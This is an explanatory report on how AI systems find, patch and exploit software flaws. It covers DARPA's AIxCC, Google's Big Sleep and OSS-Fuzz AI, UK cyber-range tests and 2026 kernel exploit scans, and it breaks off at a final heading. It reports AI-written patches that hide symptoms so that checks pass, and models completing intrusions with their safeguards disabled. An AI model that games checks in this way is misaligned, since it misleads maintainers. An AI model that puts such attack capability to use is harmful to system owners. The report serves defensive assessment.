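# What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge implies about AI hacking ability and who gains from it

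## The competition, Google's bug-finding systems and the dispute over them

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Teams competed to build software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. Their systems made heavy use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Google has built two systems with a similar purpose, Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz AI. All of this work is meant for defence, but a program that can find a flaw for the software's maintainers can find the same flaw for an attacker. The results have therefore become evidence in an argument about how much AI will help attackers.

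### One flaw, two paths

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. Suppose a volunteer maintains a free library called PhotoTag, which other programs use to read the captions inside image files. PhotoTag sets aside room for 256 characters. Each file records the length of its caption, and PhotoTag copies that many characters without checking that they fit. A caption that is too long therefore overwrites whatever is next to that space in memory. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maintainer does not know about it.

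Someone now finds the flaw, perhaps by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. PhotoTag doesn't run on its own, so fuzzing it requires a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger program. One of those inputs has a caption of 300 characters, and PhotoTag crashes. That file is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that triggers a flaw, typically by crashing the program. It shows that the flaw is real, but doesn't by itself give anyone control of anything.

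An attacker who holds the PoV still needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to get something the attacker wants, such as control of a machine or stolen data. With PhotoTag, the exploit would have to make the program carry out the attacker's instructions instead of crashing, and modern operating systems have protections against this. The attacker then has to carry out the intrusion against a victim, such as a clinic whose patient portal uses PhotoTag to process pictures. That means getting the file to the portal and reaching the patient records from there before anyone notices.

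The defender starts from the same crash. The maintainer writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. One line that checks the length of the caption might be enough. The maintainer then tests the patch and releases a new version of PhotoTag. The clinic isn't protected until the company behind the portal builds the new version into its product and the clinic installs the update. In the meantime, the clinic is running an N-day, a vulnerability that the public knows about, usually because someone has published a fix, but that is still present on systems nobody has updated. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was.

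Patches can take a long time to install. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes Jen Roberts of ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, as saying that health care takes 491 days on average to patch software. Flaws can also take a long time to find. The Heartbleed flaw sat in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before its discovery in 2014, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). A machine that finds flaws and writes patches would have helped with Heartbleed, but it would do little for a hospital more than a year behind on updates, and it might make matters worse there by adding to the stock of N-days.

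### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to AIxCC

DARPA ran an earlier competition of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. It began with more than 100 teams, according to *CGC*, DARPA's summary of the programme. It ended with a contest in Las Vegas between seven cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The finalists competed on an isolated network, using software that DARPA had commissioned for the contest and that no machine had analysed before.

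Those machines attacked one another. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by the designers of the scoring, describes the two kinds of PoV that the 2016 final accepted. The first required a system to crash a rival's program while forcing values agreed beforehand with the referee into the processor, which stood in for taking over a machine remotely. The second required it to extract four bytes from a special page of memory, which stood in for stealing a secret. Both are closer to a real attack than a plain crash is. The scoring also rewarded them. In the designers' example of a two-team game, a system that only attacked scored four points, while an opponent that did nothing scored one. A system that both attacked and defended also scored four.

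AIxCC, which DARPA announced in August 2023, moved to real software and dropped the attacks on rivals. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set out $29.5 million in prizes: up to $7 million for small businesses at the outset, $2 million for each of up to seven finalists, and $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three. ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, committed $20 million to the prizes and to putting the technology into use afterwards. A semifinal at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven.

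The semifinal also led the organisers to drop a scoring rule for the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, the most detailed study of the competition, that a semifinal system had to supply its own PoV for a flaw before it could earn anything for a patch, which put systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery at a disadvantage. Andrew Carney, who managed AIxCC for DARPA, said on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the competition stressed repair because he did not want to build systems that made life harder for open-source maintainers. Crash reports without fixes leave volunteer maintainers with more work.

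### The rules of the final

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON that August. Under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams lost access to their systems when the round opened, and the systems then ran alone for around 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that entered one of the seven systems, confirms that the rules "strictly prohibited" human interaction. The systems could connect only to the competition's servers, approved commercial language models and whatever they needed to build the software under test. Each could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

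Each task centred on a real open-source project written in C or Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in most of the 48 scored tasks, 63 in all. According to Zhang and colleagues, they wrote most of these by hand, inspired by old N-days, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. A system could also score by finding a zero-day that nobody had planted.

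Each task came with the source code, tools for building it and ready-made harnesses. In 16 of the 48 tasks, the system had twelve hours to search the whole project. The other 32 also supplied a recent change to the code, set a six-hour limit and counted only flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. This format realistically reflects how a developer checks new code before accepting it, but it also makes the search much narrower. Attackers can get the same materials for open-source software, since the code, its change history and many harnesses are public, but they usually cannot get them for closed commercial software.

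For scoring purposes a vulnerability was a flaw that produced a "harness-reachable crash". A PoV that reliably reproduced one earned 2 points at the start of a task and 1 at the deadline. A patch earned 6 points at the start and 3 at the deadline. In both cases the full value was multiplied by

0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

so that a patch halfway through brought 4.5 points. To count, a patch had to leave the program working, as judged by a set of functional tests, and had to stop every PoV for that flaw from any team or from the organisers. DARPA ruled out cures of the sort that remove a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

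Systems could earn up to 1 point for correctly judging whether a bug report was true, and up to 7 for pairing a PoV with the right patch and report, with a penalty for wrong pairings. The score on each task was then multiplied by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate, so a system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 per cent.

If PhotoTag had been one of the projects, a system that crashed it in the first moments and did nothing more would have scored 2 points. A system that also patched it immediately and paired the patch with the crash would have scored 12: 2 for the PoV, 6 for the patch and 4 for the pairing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the weights reflect how much developer time each submission saves. Because finding a vulnerability earns so few points by itself, the ranking is a poor guide to how well a system finds them, which is the ability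 that would interest an attacker most.

The scoring covered the attacker's path only as far as the PoV. No system had to turn a crash into control of a machine or defeat an operating system's protections. None had to find a computer running the software, reach it over a network, take anything from it or avoid detection. A crash through a harness does not establish that an outsider could reach the faulty code in a finished product, because the harness calls that code directly. Systems did not need to write a harness to score either, because DARPA left the final's five tasks without harnesses out of the scoring. The defender's path ended at a patch that passed the organisers' checks. It did not include the maintainer's decision to release the patch or the clinic's decision to install it.

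### The sponsors and Google's own systems

The companies that make the models helped pay for the competition. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists $350,000 in model credits each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for the final, or $50,000 per company for each of the seven teams. These credits were for developing the systems and were separate from the spending limits in the scored round. For the semifinal, the same three companies gave smaller credits, and Microsoft gave credits for Azure, its cloud service. According to the winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the organisers also negotiated usage limits for Anthropic's models that were more than four times as high as the standard ones. DARPA's rules barred the sponsoring companies from competing.

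These companies have an interest in how people read the results. They sell language models, so a finding that the models repair critical software cheaply is good publicity, and it gives them a defence for releasing models that might also help criminals. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, also received about 94 per cent of what the teams spent on models in the final, according to Zhang and colleagues. By 2026 both had their own bug-hunting tools to promote, and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive was presenting the open-source systems from AIxCC as a much cheaper alternative to those tools.

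This is a reason to check what the organisers measured before accepting a sponsor's summary, but it doesn't make the scores wrong. DARPA set and marked the tasks, and other researchers can rerun the systems. Zhang and colleagues also have ties to the competition, since they include members of the winning team and employees of Kudu Dynamics, the contractor that organised it. They are nonetheless frank about the systems' failures.

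Google (2024) says that, besides contributing credits, its engineers helped design the challenges and tried out the competition with a system of their own. The final drew its tasks from projects in OSS-Fuzz, a free service through which Google has fuzzed important open-source software since 2016. Carney recalls that one team's discovery of a real flaw in the database program SQLite in turn inspired researchers at Google, who said so in a blog post.

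Big Sleep is an AI agent that examines real software for unknown flaws much as a human researcher would. It comes from the laboratory Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In OSS-Fuzz AI, Google uses language models to write new harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, so that fuzzing reaches code the existing harnesses miss.

### What is in dispute

Automated bug-finding is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful purposes. DARPA wanted the AIxCC systems to spread, and its *Open Source Archive* offers all seven for download, along with the competition's tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the designs to generate exploits automatically, but reply that the systems repair flaws as well as find them. Whether that reply is good enough depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a change in technology helps attackers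 or defenders more. Who gains also depends on maintainers, who have to review the patches, and on hospitals, which have to install them.

A high score in AIxCC also does not measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than with the tools available without it. The competing systems combined language models with ordinary fuzzers, and where a fuzzer alone would have found the flaw, the model gives an attacker little extra help. Uplift also depends on who the attacker is. In 2023 Trail of Bits helped the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce assess the hacking abilities of language models. Trail of Bits (2024) describes a framework that rated what a model could do alone separately from how much it could raise the skill of a novice or intermediate human. AIxCC kept humans out altogether. It is unclear how much its results, or Google's, can reveal about the help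 a frontier model gives to a person who wants to break in.

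## Controlled tests of finding, fixing and exploiting flaws

### How a finalist system worked

Most of the AIxCC finalists searched for flaws in two ways at once. One was fuzzing with help from a language model. A fuzzer that alters PhotoTag's input files at random mostly produces invalid images, which the library rejects before reading a caption. According to Zhang and colleagues, six of the seven teams therefore had a model study the code and work out what a valid input looks like. The models then wrote short Python programs that generated such inputs for the fuzzers to start from. In several systems, when the fuzzer got stuck, a model also wrote inputs meant to get past the check blocking it.

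In the other method, a model first listed places in the code that looked faulty and dropped the weaker candidates, usually with help from older tools that scan for risky patterns. In PhotoTag, it might have flagged the missing check on caption length. An agent, meaning a model that can run tools and act on the results, then tried to build an input that would trigger the suspected flaw. Five teams had such agents, and they also passed failed attempts to the fuzzer, hoping it would turn a near miss into a crash.

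The flaws a model reports are often not real, but a crash is easy to check. The systems could therefore have their models generate many candidate flaws and keep only those that led to a crash. An attacker can filter a model's output in the same way.

Once a system had a PoV, it usually turned to repair. A model looked for the cause of the crash and proposed a change to the code. The system then rebuilt the program, ran the PoV again and, in all but one case, ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model tried again. Atlantis, the winning system, had eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one of them produced a patch that passed. Its builders, Team Atlanta, who come from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, warn that a PoV is an imperfect check on a patch because a change can stop the crash and leave the flaw in place, for example by wrapping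 a Java program in code that catches and ignores every error.

### What the systems found and fixed

According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. These totals count a flaw if any one system found or patched it, so they overstate what a single system could do. Atlantis earned 79.6 points for proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), worth at most 2 points each, so it found at least 40 flaws, counting both planted and real ones. In the semifinal a year earlier, all the systems combined found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15.

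Sources give two sets of percentages for the final, in which the systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides from the ceremony, gave 77 per cent found and 61 per cent patched, based on a total of 70. DARPA later revised the total to 63, which raised the percentages to 86 and 68. DARPA's corrected text mistakenly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the vulnerabilities "identified". The 43 patched are 68 per cent of all 63 vulnerabilities and 80 per cent of the 54 that the systems found.

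The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, 12 in Java projects and 6 in C, although one project's maintainers found and patched one of them in parallel. The systems wrote 11 patches for these flaws, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later used the full competition records and counted 12 patches and 25 real flaws across ten projects. Every team found at least one real flaw.

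Kudu Dynamics has been reporting these flaws to maintainers with help from two outside groups, OSTIF and ADALogics. They give maintainers the PoV and repair advice, and withhold the details from the public until a fix is out or 90 days have passed. The systems found the flaws in six days, but disclosure began shortly after the August 2025 announcement and was still going on when Zhang and colleagues wrote their study in 2026. The systems wrote the 12 patches, and it is unclear how many of the 25 flaws the maintainers have fixed.

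The ranking is weaker evidence of the systems' ability than these totals, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to stability. Atlantis won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. The systems from Trail of Bits and from Theori, the company that came third, competed well early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because of the Wireshark task, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse came last after the machine that coordinated its system ran out of memory. Theori would have come second without a penalty for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have reached the top three if it had kept running reliably.

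Breakdowns like these were damaging because nobody could step in to repair them. An attacker whose system runs out of disk space can delete some files and restart it. In this respect, the final's results probably understate what the same systems could do with a person maintaining them.

### What a flaw cost

DARPA said that the systems spent an average of about $152 per "competition task", and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides label the same figure as the cost per "task success", and count each PoV, patch, assessment of a bug report or bundle (a pairing of related submissions) as a success. A system that crashed PhotoTag, patched it and paired the crash with the patch would have had three successes from one flaw, so $152 is not the average cost of dealing with a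 flaw.

The slides list total spending of $359,000, which at $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. That seems to be more than the competition allowed. The seven systems would have had 1,939 successes if each had found, patched and bundled all 63 planted and 25 real flaws and judged all 13 bug reports that the organisers sent out. DARPA's count therefore seems to include duplicates. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, which would be about half of the total if each one counted.

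Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 planted vulnerabilities found gives about $6,600 each. This figure is more realistic, but it overstates what one good system would cost to run, because seven systems searched the same code and often found the same flaws. Including the 25 real flaws lowers it to about $4,500. Neither figure includes salaries or the teams' two years of development. An attacker wouldn't have to pay for that development, because DARPA has released the systems.

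Only $82,000 of the total went on language models. The rest paid for cloud computing.

### What the language models added

Uplift depends on how many of these flaws an ordinary fuzzer would have found. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran standard fuzzers in parallel on the harnesses that led to planted vulnerabilities, with 16 processor cores per harness, for up to six hours at a time. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities.

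The competing systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities, including 22 that the fuzzers had missed. The fuzzers had also found the other 32, so an attacker could have found those in 2025 without a model. The models contributed most in Java. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted vulnerabilities in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where the systems found 14 more.

Of those 22 extra flaws, 15 came from tasks in which the system also received a recent change to the code. The changes that contained planted vulnerabilities were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, whereas Wireshark has 4.9 million lines. A model given such a change can read those lines, find the mistake and work backwards to an input that triggers it. Attackers sometimes have a similar clue, because a published fix shows which lines contained an N-day. AIxCC didn't test that case, since its changes introduced flaws instead of removing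 them, but reading either kind of change takes much the same skill.

The models' other strength was producing inputs that random changes rarely get right. Some flaws could be reached only through a complicated file format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, and others only if the input survived decompression or matched a particular text pattern. The models could get these requirements from the source code. They did badly when the input had to pass through several steps of encryption, because small errors built up.

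This comparison is the best available evidence of what the models added in AIxCC, but it is indirect, because nobody has run the seven systems with their models switched off. Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of the gain because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways, and three teams that added little except models to basic fuzzing still found flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Fuzzing for longer, or with better starting inputs, might also have found more than 34 flaws.

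### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested how reliably automatic checks identify correct patches. They gave two simpler patching agents a working PoV for each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, then had experts review the patches. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and MultiRetrieval, one of the agents inside Atlantis. Both used a model from early 2025. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 38 per cent of Claude Code's and 46 per cent of MultiRetrieval's were wrong. The figures for the more accurate competition systems, from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, were 16 and 21 per cent.

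Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Others closed one route to the flaw and left another open. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but made the colours at the edges of pictures wrong. No test checked for this, so a maintainer who trusted the tests would have shipped the patch.

Newer models are better at patching. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the experiment on the same 63 flaws. The best agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45, up from 33 for Claude Code in the original test. About 20 per cent of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

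AI agents score lower on stricter tests. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in C and C++ programs, tested 11 agents, including the top three AIxCC systems. It was designed to exclude fixes that a model had memorised, and it checked both that the flaw was gone and that the program still behaved correctly. The three strongest agents stopped the original crash in over 97 per cent of cases but properly solved only about half of the tasks. Across all the agents, judging a patch by the original crash alone inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. Sixty-seven of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an Open Source Security Foundation guide for developers.

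The worst results come from 1Password, the password manager company. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Google Chrome. They chose flaws recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes, and complex enough that the official patch had changed several files, functions or code paths. They also varied how freely the model could work and how good its instructions were. Tarre (2026) reports in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* that 53.9 per cent of the 6,080 patches left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both. Only 26.0 per cent fixed the flaw without materially changing how the program behaved.

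News reports often left out that these figures describe six difficult flaws. The grading is also open to doubt, because the two models marked the patches themselves and people checked the cases where the models disagreed. Trail of Bits later reviewed the data and found that some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or had forbidden them to test their work. By its count, summarised by Wheeler, 86 per cent of the patches it examined blocked the exploit supplied with the task. It calls that figure far too generous as a measure of repair, for the reason PatchBench shows. Trail of Bits isn't neutral either. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that it was OpenAI's partner in a patching project that the study criticises, and that the study's three authors used to work there. She also accuses the study of arithmetic errors and of ignoring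 earlier research.

Another complaint is that the study has no human baseline. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a furious blog post, points out that in both codebases where the study allows a check on human fixes, the first human fix was also defective. Two cases are too few for a rate, but the point is fair, because a 26 per cent success rate means little until someone measures how often programmers succeed at the same task. 1Password has since acknowledged, in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, feedback that its choice of constraints may have held the models back.

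PatchBench is the better guide to how often current agents get a patch right, because it covers far more flaws and doesn't rely on deliberately poor instructions. A success rate of about half is still low for software that people depend on. It also puts defenders at a disadvantage that AIxCC's scoring partly hid, because a machine can confirm within moments that an input crashes a program, while a person may have to spend hours checking that a patch is right.

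### From a crash to a break-in

AIxCC did not test the steps after the crash. The most demanding public test of those steps comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

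The hardest of these, Zero Energy, imitates a large organisation's network. Most such exercises contain a route that the designers left open for the attacker, but Zero Energy has none, and its design went through a security review, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model has to find a way in that the designers didn't intend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of this progress surprised the institute.

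GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also gives several reasons for caution. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, so the public couldn't simply repeat the test with the version they can buy. All 12 runs took place on one network, Zero Energy, so they show that the model can break into that network reliably but are weaker evidence of how many others it could break into.

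The absence of defenders may matter most. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a range of smaller exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but the rate in avoiding detection rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra also failed against the targets with the strongest protection. OpenAI's own tests also showed that the model could exploit flaws. According to Fortune (2026), it found two zero-days and used them in a working attack.

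None of this was visible in AIxCC, whose systems ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The competition did establish that, by mid-2025, machines working alone could search large real programs and trigger flaws in them, including some that standard fuzzing missed. Finding and triggering a flaw is the first step for an attacker who wants a new zero-day. The British test shows that models can now carry out a whole intrusion under favourable conditions, but it also had the machines work alone, as AIxCC did. Measuring how much models help human attackers would take an experiment in which people of varying skill attempt the same attack with and without a model.

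## Evidence from real software and real attacks

The AIxCC organisers had planted most of the flaws in the final, so they knew what there was to find. Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so a company that reports 500 new ones can't say what share it has found. It also chooses which results to publish. But attackers could use the flaws these companies find against real victims, and some of the companies went further than AIxCC by building working exploits.

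### Big Sleep

Big Sleep usually starts from a flaw that somebody has already fixed and looks for similar ones that the fix missed, a method called variant analysis. For instance, PhotoTag's maintainer might add the missing length check for captions but overlook the same mistake in the code that reads the photographer's name. Google Project Zero (2024) chose this method because a known flaw gives a language model a specific idea to test, and because attackers were already doing it by hand.

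For the first large test, the team collected recent changes to SQLite, a database program built into many other products, and gave the agent each change with the developers' description of it. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and could browse the code and watch the program run. In the run that succeeded, the agent identified a possible flaw and adapted one of SQLite's own tests to check for it. The test failed because a component was missing, so the agent substituted a built-in one, tried again and crashed the program. The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from. SQLite uses −1 as a special marker in a field that normally holds a column's position, but one function treated the marker as a real position and wrote to the wrong part of memory.

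Google reported the flaw in early October 2024. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release, so no user had to install an update and attackers had no N-day to exploit. The team thought an attacker could probably have exploited the flaw, but the agent only triggered a crash, as the AIxCC systems did.

The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time, or under ten hours on a 16-core machine. Google Project Zero admits that the fuzzer was also poorly suited to database queries. In 2024 it thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably find at least as many flaws as Big Sleep. It did not report how many runs found nothing.

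Google made a much bigger claim in July 2025, when Walker (2025), its president of global affairs, announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which had been "known only to threat actors". (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw.

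Human analysts detected the attackers before Big Sleep found the flaw. A Google spokesperson said in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that the company's threat intelligence group had found signs of attackers preparing a zero-day but couldn't tell what the flaw was. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. The agent therefore searched with a hint that most defenders wouldn't have.

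Google wouldn't say who the attackers were or what clues they had left, so we don't know how good the hint was. It also refused to give SecurityWeek technical details. *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, SecurityWeek's article, could find no public report of anyone ever exploiting an SQLite flaw in an attack. The flaw was real, because SQLite's developers released a fix in late June, but the claim that attackers knew about it and were about to use it rests on Google's word.

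Google later published 20 more flaws that Big Sleep had found. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, they were in widely used open-source programs, including a multimedia framework and a set of printer filters, and their potential impact ranged from low to high.

### OSS-Fuzz AI

Google had been fuzzing SQLite for years through OSS-Fuzz but missed the flaw that Big Sleep found in 2024, because the harness didn't include the component that contained it. To fill such gaps, OSS-Fuzz AI uses a language model to write the missing harnesses, and an ordinary fuzzer then searches for bugs. In Big Sleep, the model itself generates the hypotheses about what might be wrong and the inputs to try.

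Using the model this way is cheap because a harness, once written, can test new versions of the code without using the model again. But a badly written harness may call the code in a way no real program would, producing crashes that don't matter. Google reported in November 2024 that the approach had found 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL, and had extended fuzzing to more than 370,000 additional lines of code. An attacker could use the same method to search code that nobody has fuzzed before.

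### The large scans of 2026

By 2026, companies were reporting hundreds of flaws found with AI. Anthropic announced more than 500 found with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecurityWeek reported that Mozilla had found over 270 in its Firefox browser with the help of the newer Claude Mythos. Google fixed 1,072 bugs in its Chrome browser, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Google's AI tools now check changes to Chrome every day, and in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Companies outside the United States have this ability too. TechSpot (2026) credits GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects.

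Anthropic also tested how well its models could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla had already patched these flaws. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Just a month earlier, the company had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Many of the 181 successful attempts may have used the same flaw, and they worked against the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's defences.

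OpenAI ran a larger search in October 2026, targeting the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. It used GPT-6 Cyber, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Leong's *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026) outlines the process. Some agents chose parts of the code worth examining, and others read them for mistakes. A third group tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine. The last group tried to build exploits and drafted patches for people to review.

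Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the agents flagged 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 and built 1,169 working exploits. Many of these relied on the same flaws, which left 948 distinct exploits. The virtual machines ran a standard version of Linux with its protections switched on. OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted.

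AIxCC required no exploits, so this run is much stronger evidence of what a model could do for an attacker. But it covers only part of a break-in, because each of the 948 flaws lets someone who already has limited access to a machine become its administrator. An attacker would need a different flaw to get into the clinic's server. Once they had used PhotoTag to run a few instructions there, they could use one of the 948 flaws to take over the whole server.

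The run cost $1.2 million in model use, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, or roughly $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. In July, OpenAI had spent $513,690 exploiting 166 kernel flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $3,090 each. The cost per flaw fell by nearly 60 per cent in three months, even though kernel developers were fixing flaws during that time.

OpenAI's $1,270 isn't comparable with the roughly $4,500 per flaw in AIxCC, which covers seven overlapping searches and consists mostly of cloud computing. Counting only the $82,000 that the teams spent on language models gives about $1,040 per flaw, slightly less than OpenAI's figure. But that money paid for a crash and often a patch, never an exploit. If OpenAI had stopped after reproducing the flaws, roughly where AIxCC stopped, its 1,724 flaws would have cost at most $700 each. OpenAI's figure also reflects its own prices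 and leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system and checked its results.

These searches haven't come close to finding every flaw. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had already searched with Mythos.

### How many flaws get fixed

OpenAI's search and the analysis of its results took ten days. Its researchers reviewed the findings before sending the kernel's developers hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious. By the end of the ten days, according to Radar Digital, the developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws (about 6 per cent), were preparing patches for another 43 and were discussing 299 in public. They did some of this work independently of OpenAI. Ten days is too short to judge how fast they are fixing the flaws.

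The figures for Anthropic cover a longer period and look worse. They come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with Mythos. By November 2026 Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings, made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

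The count of 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, and developers usually publish these entries with a fix. Even if all 442 had fixes, they would make up little more than 1 per cent of the findings.

Many reports are also of little use to the people who receive them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities. Anthropic says 94.2 per cent of its findings are genuine. Both figures could be right if many of the reports describe real bugs that curl's maintainers don't consider a security risk, but a maintainer has to read each report either way. VulnCheck complains that maintainers have to check the scanner's findings themselves, and it questions how Anthropic's percentage treats the 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn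 findings. Anthropic's own researchers are short of time too. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, used Claude to find a kernel flaw dating from 2003, and told a security conference that he had hundreds more possible flaws he hadn't had time to check.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that many maintainers already have more reports to sort through and no more time to do it, and that "discovery alone does not protect users". To address this, OpenAI runs a programme with Trail of Bits in which security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them and help with the patches.

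Large projects seem to be coping better. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, has charted the number of CVEs fixed in each release. TechSpot reports that the number rose to nearly 2,000 after several years at about 500. Chrome had received more bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025, so Google changed its bounty programme to favour flaws that its own AI tools weren't already catching. Few volunteer projects could fix four times as many flaws, or turn reports away because their own AI tools were already catching those flaws.

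Even when developers fix a vulnerability quickly, users remain exposed until the update reaches them. Google warns that attackers can study a Chrome fix as soon as it appears in the public code.

### What attackers have done with AI

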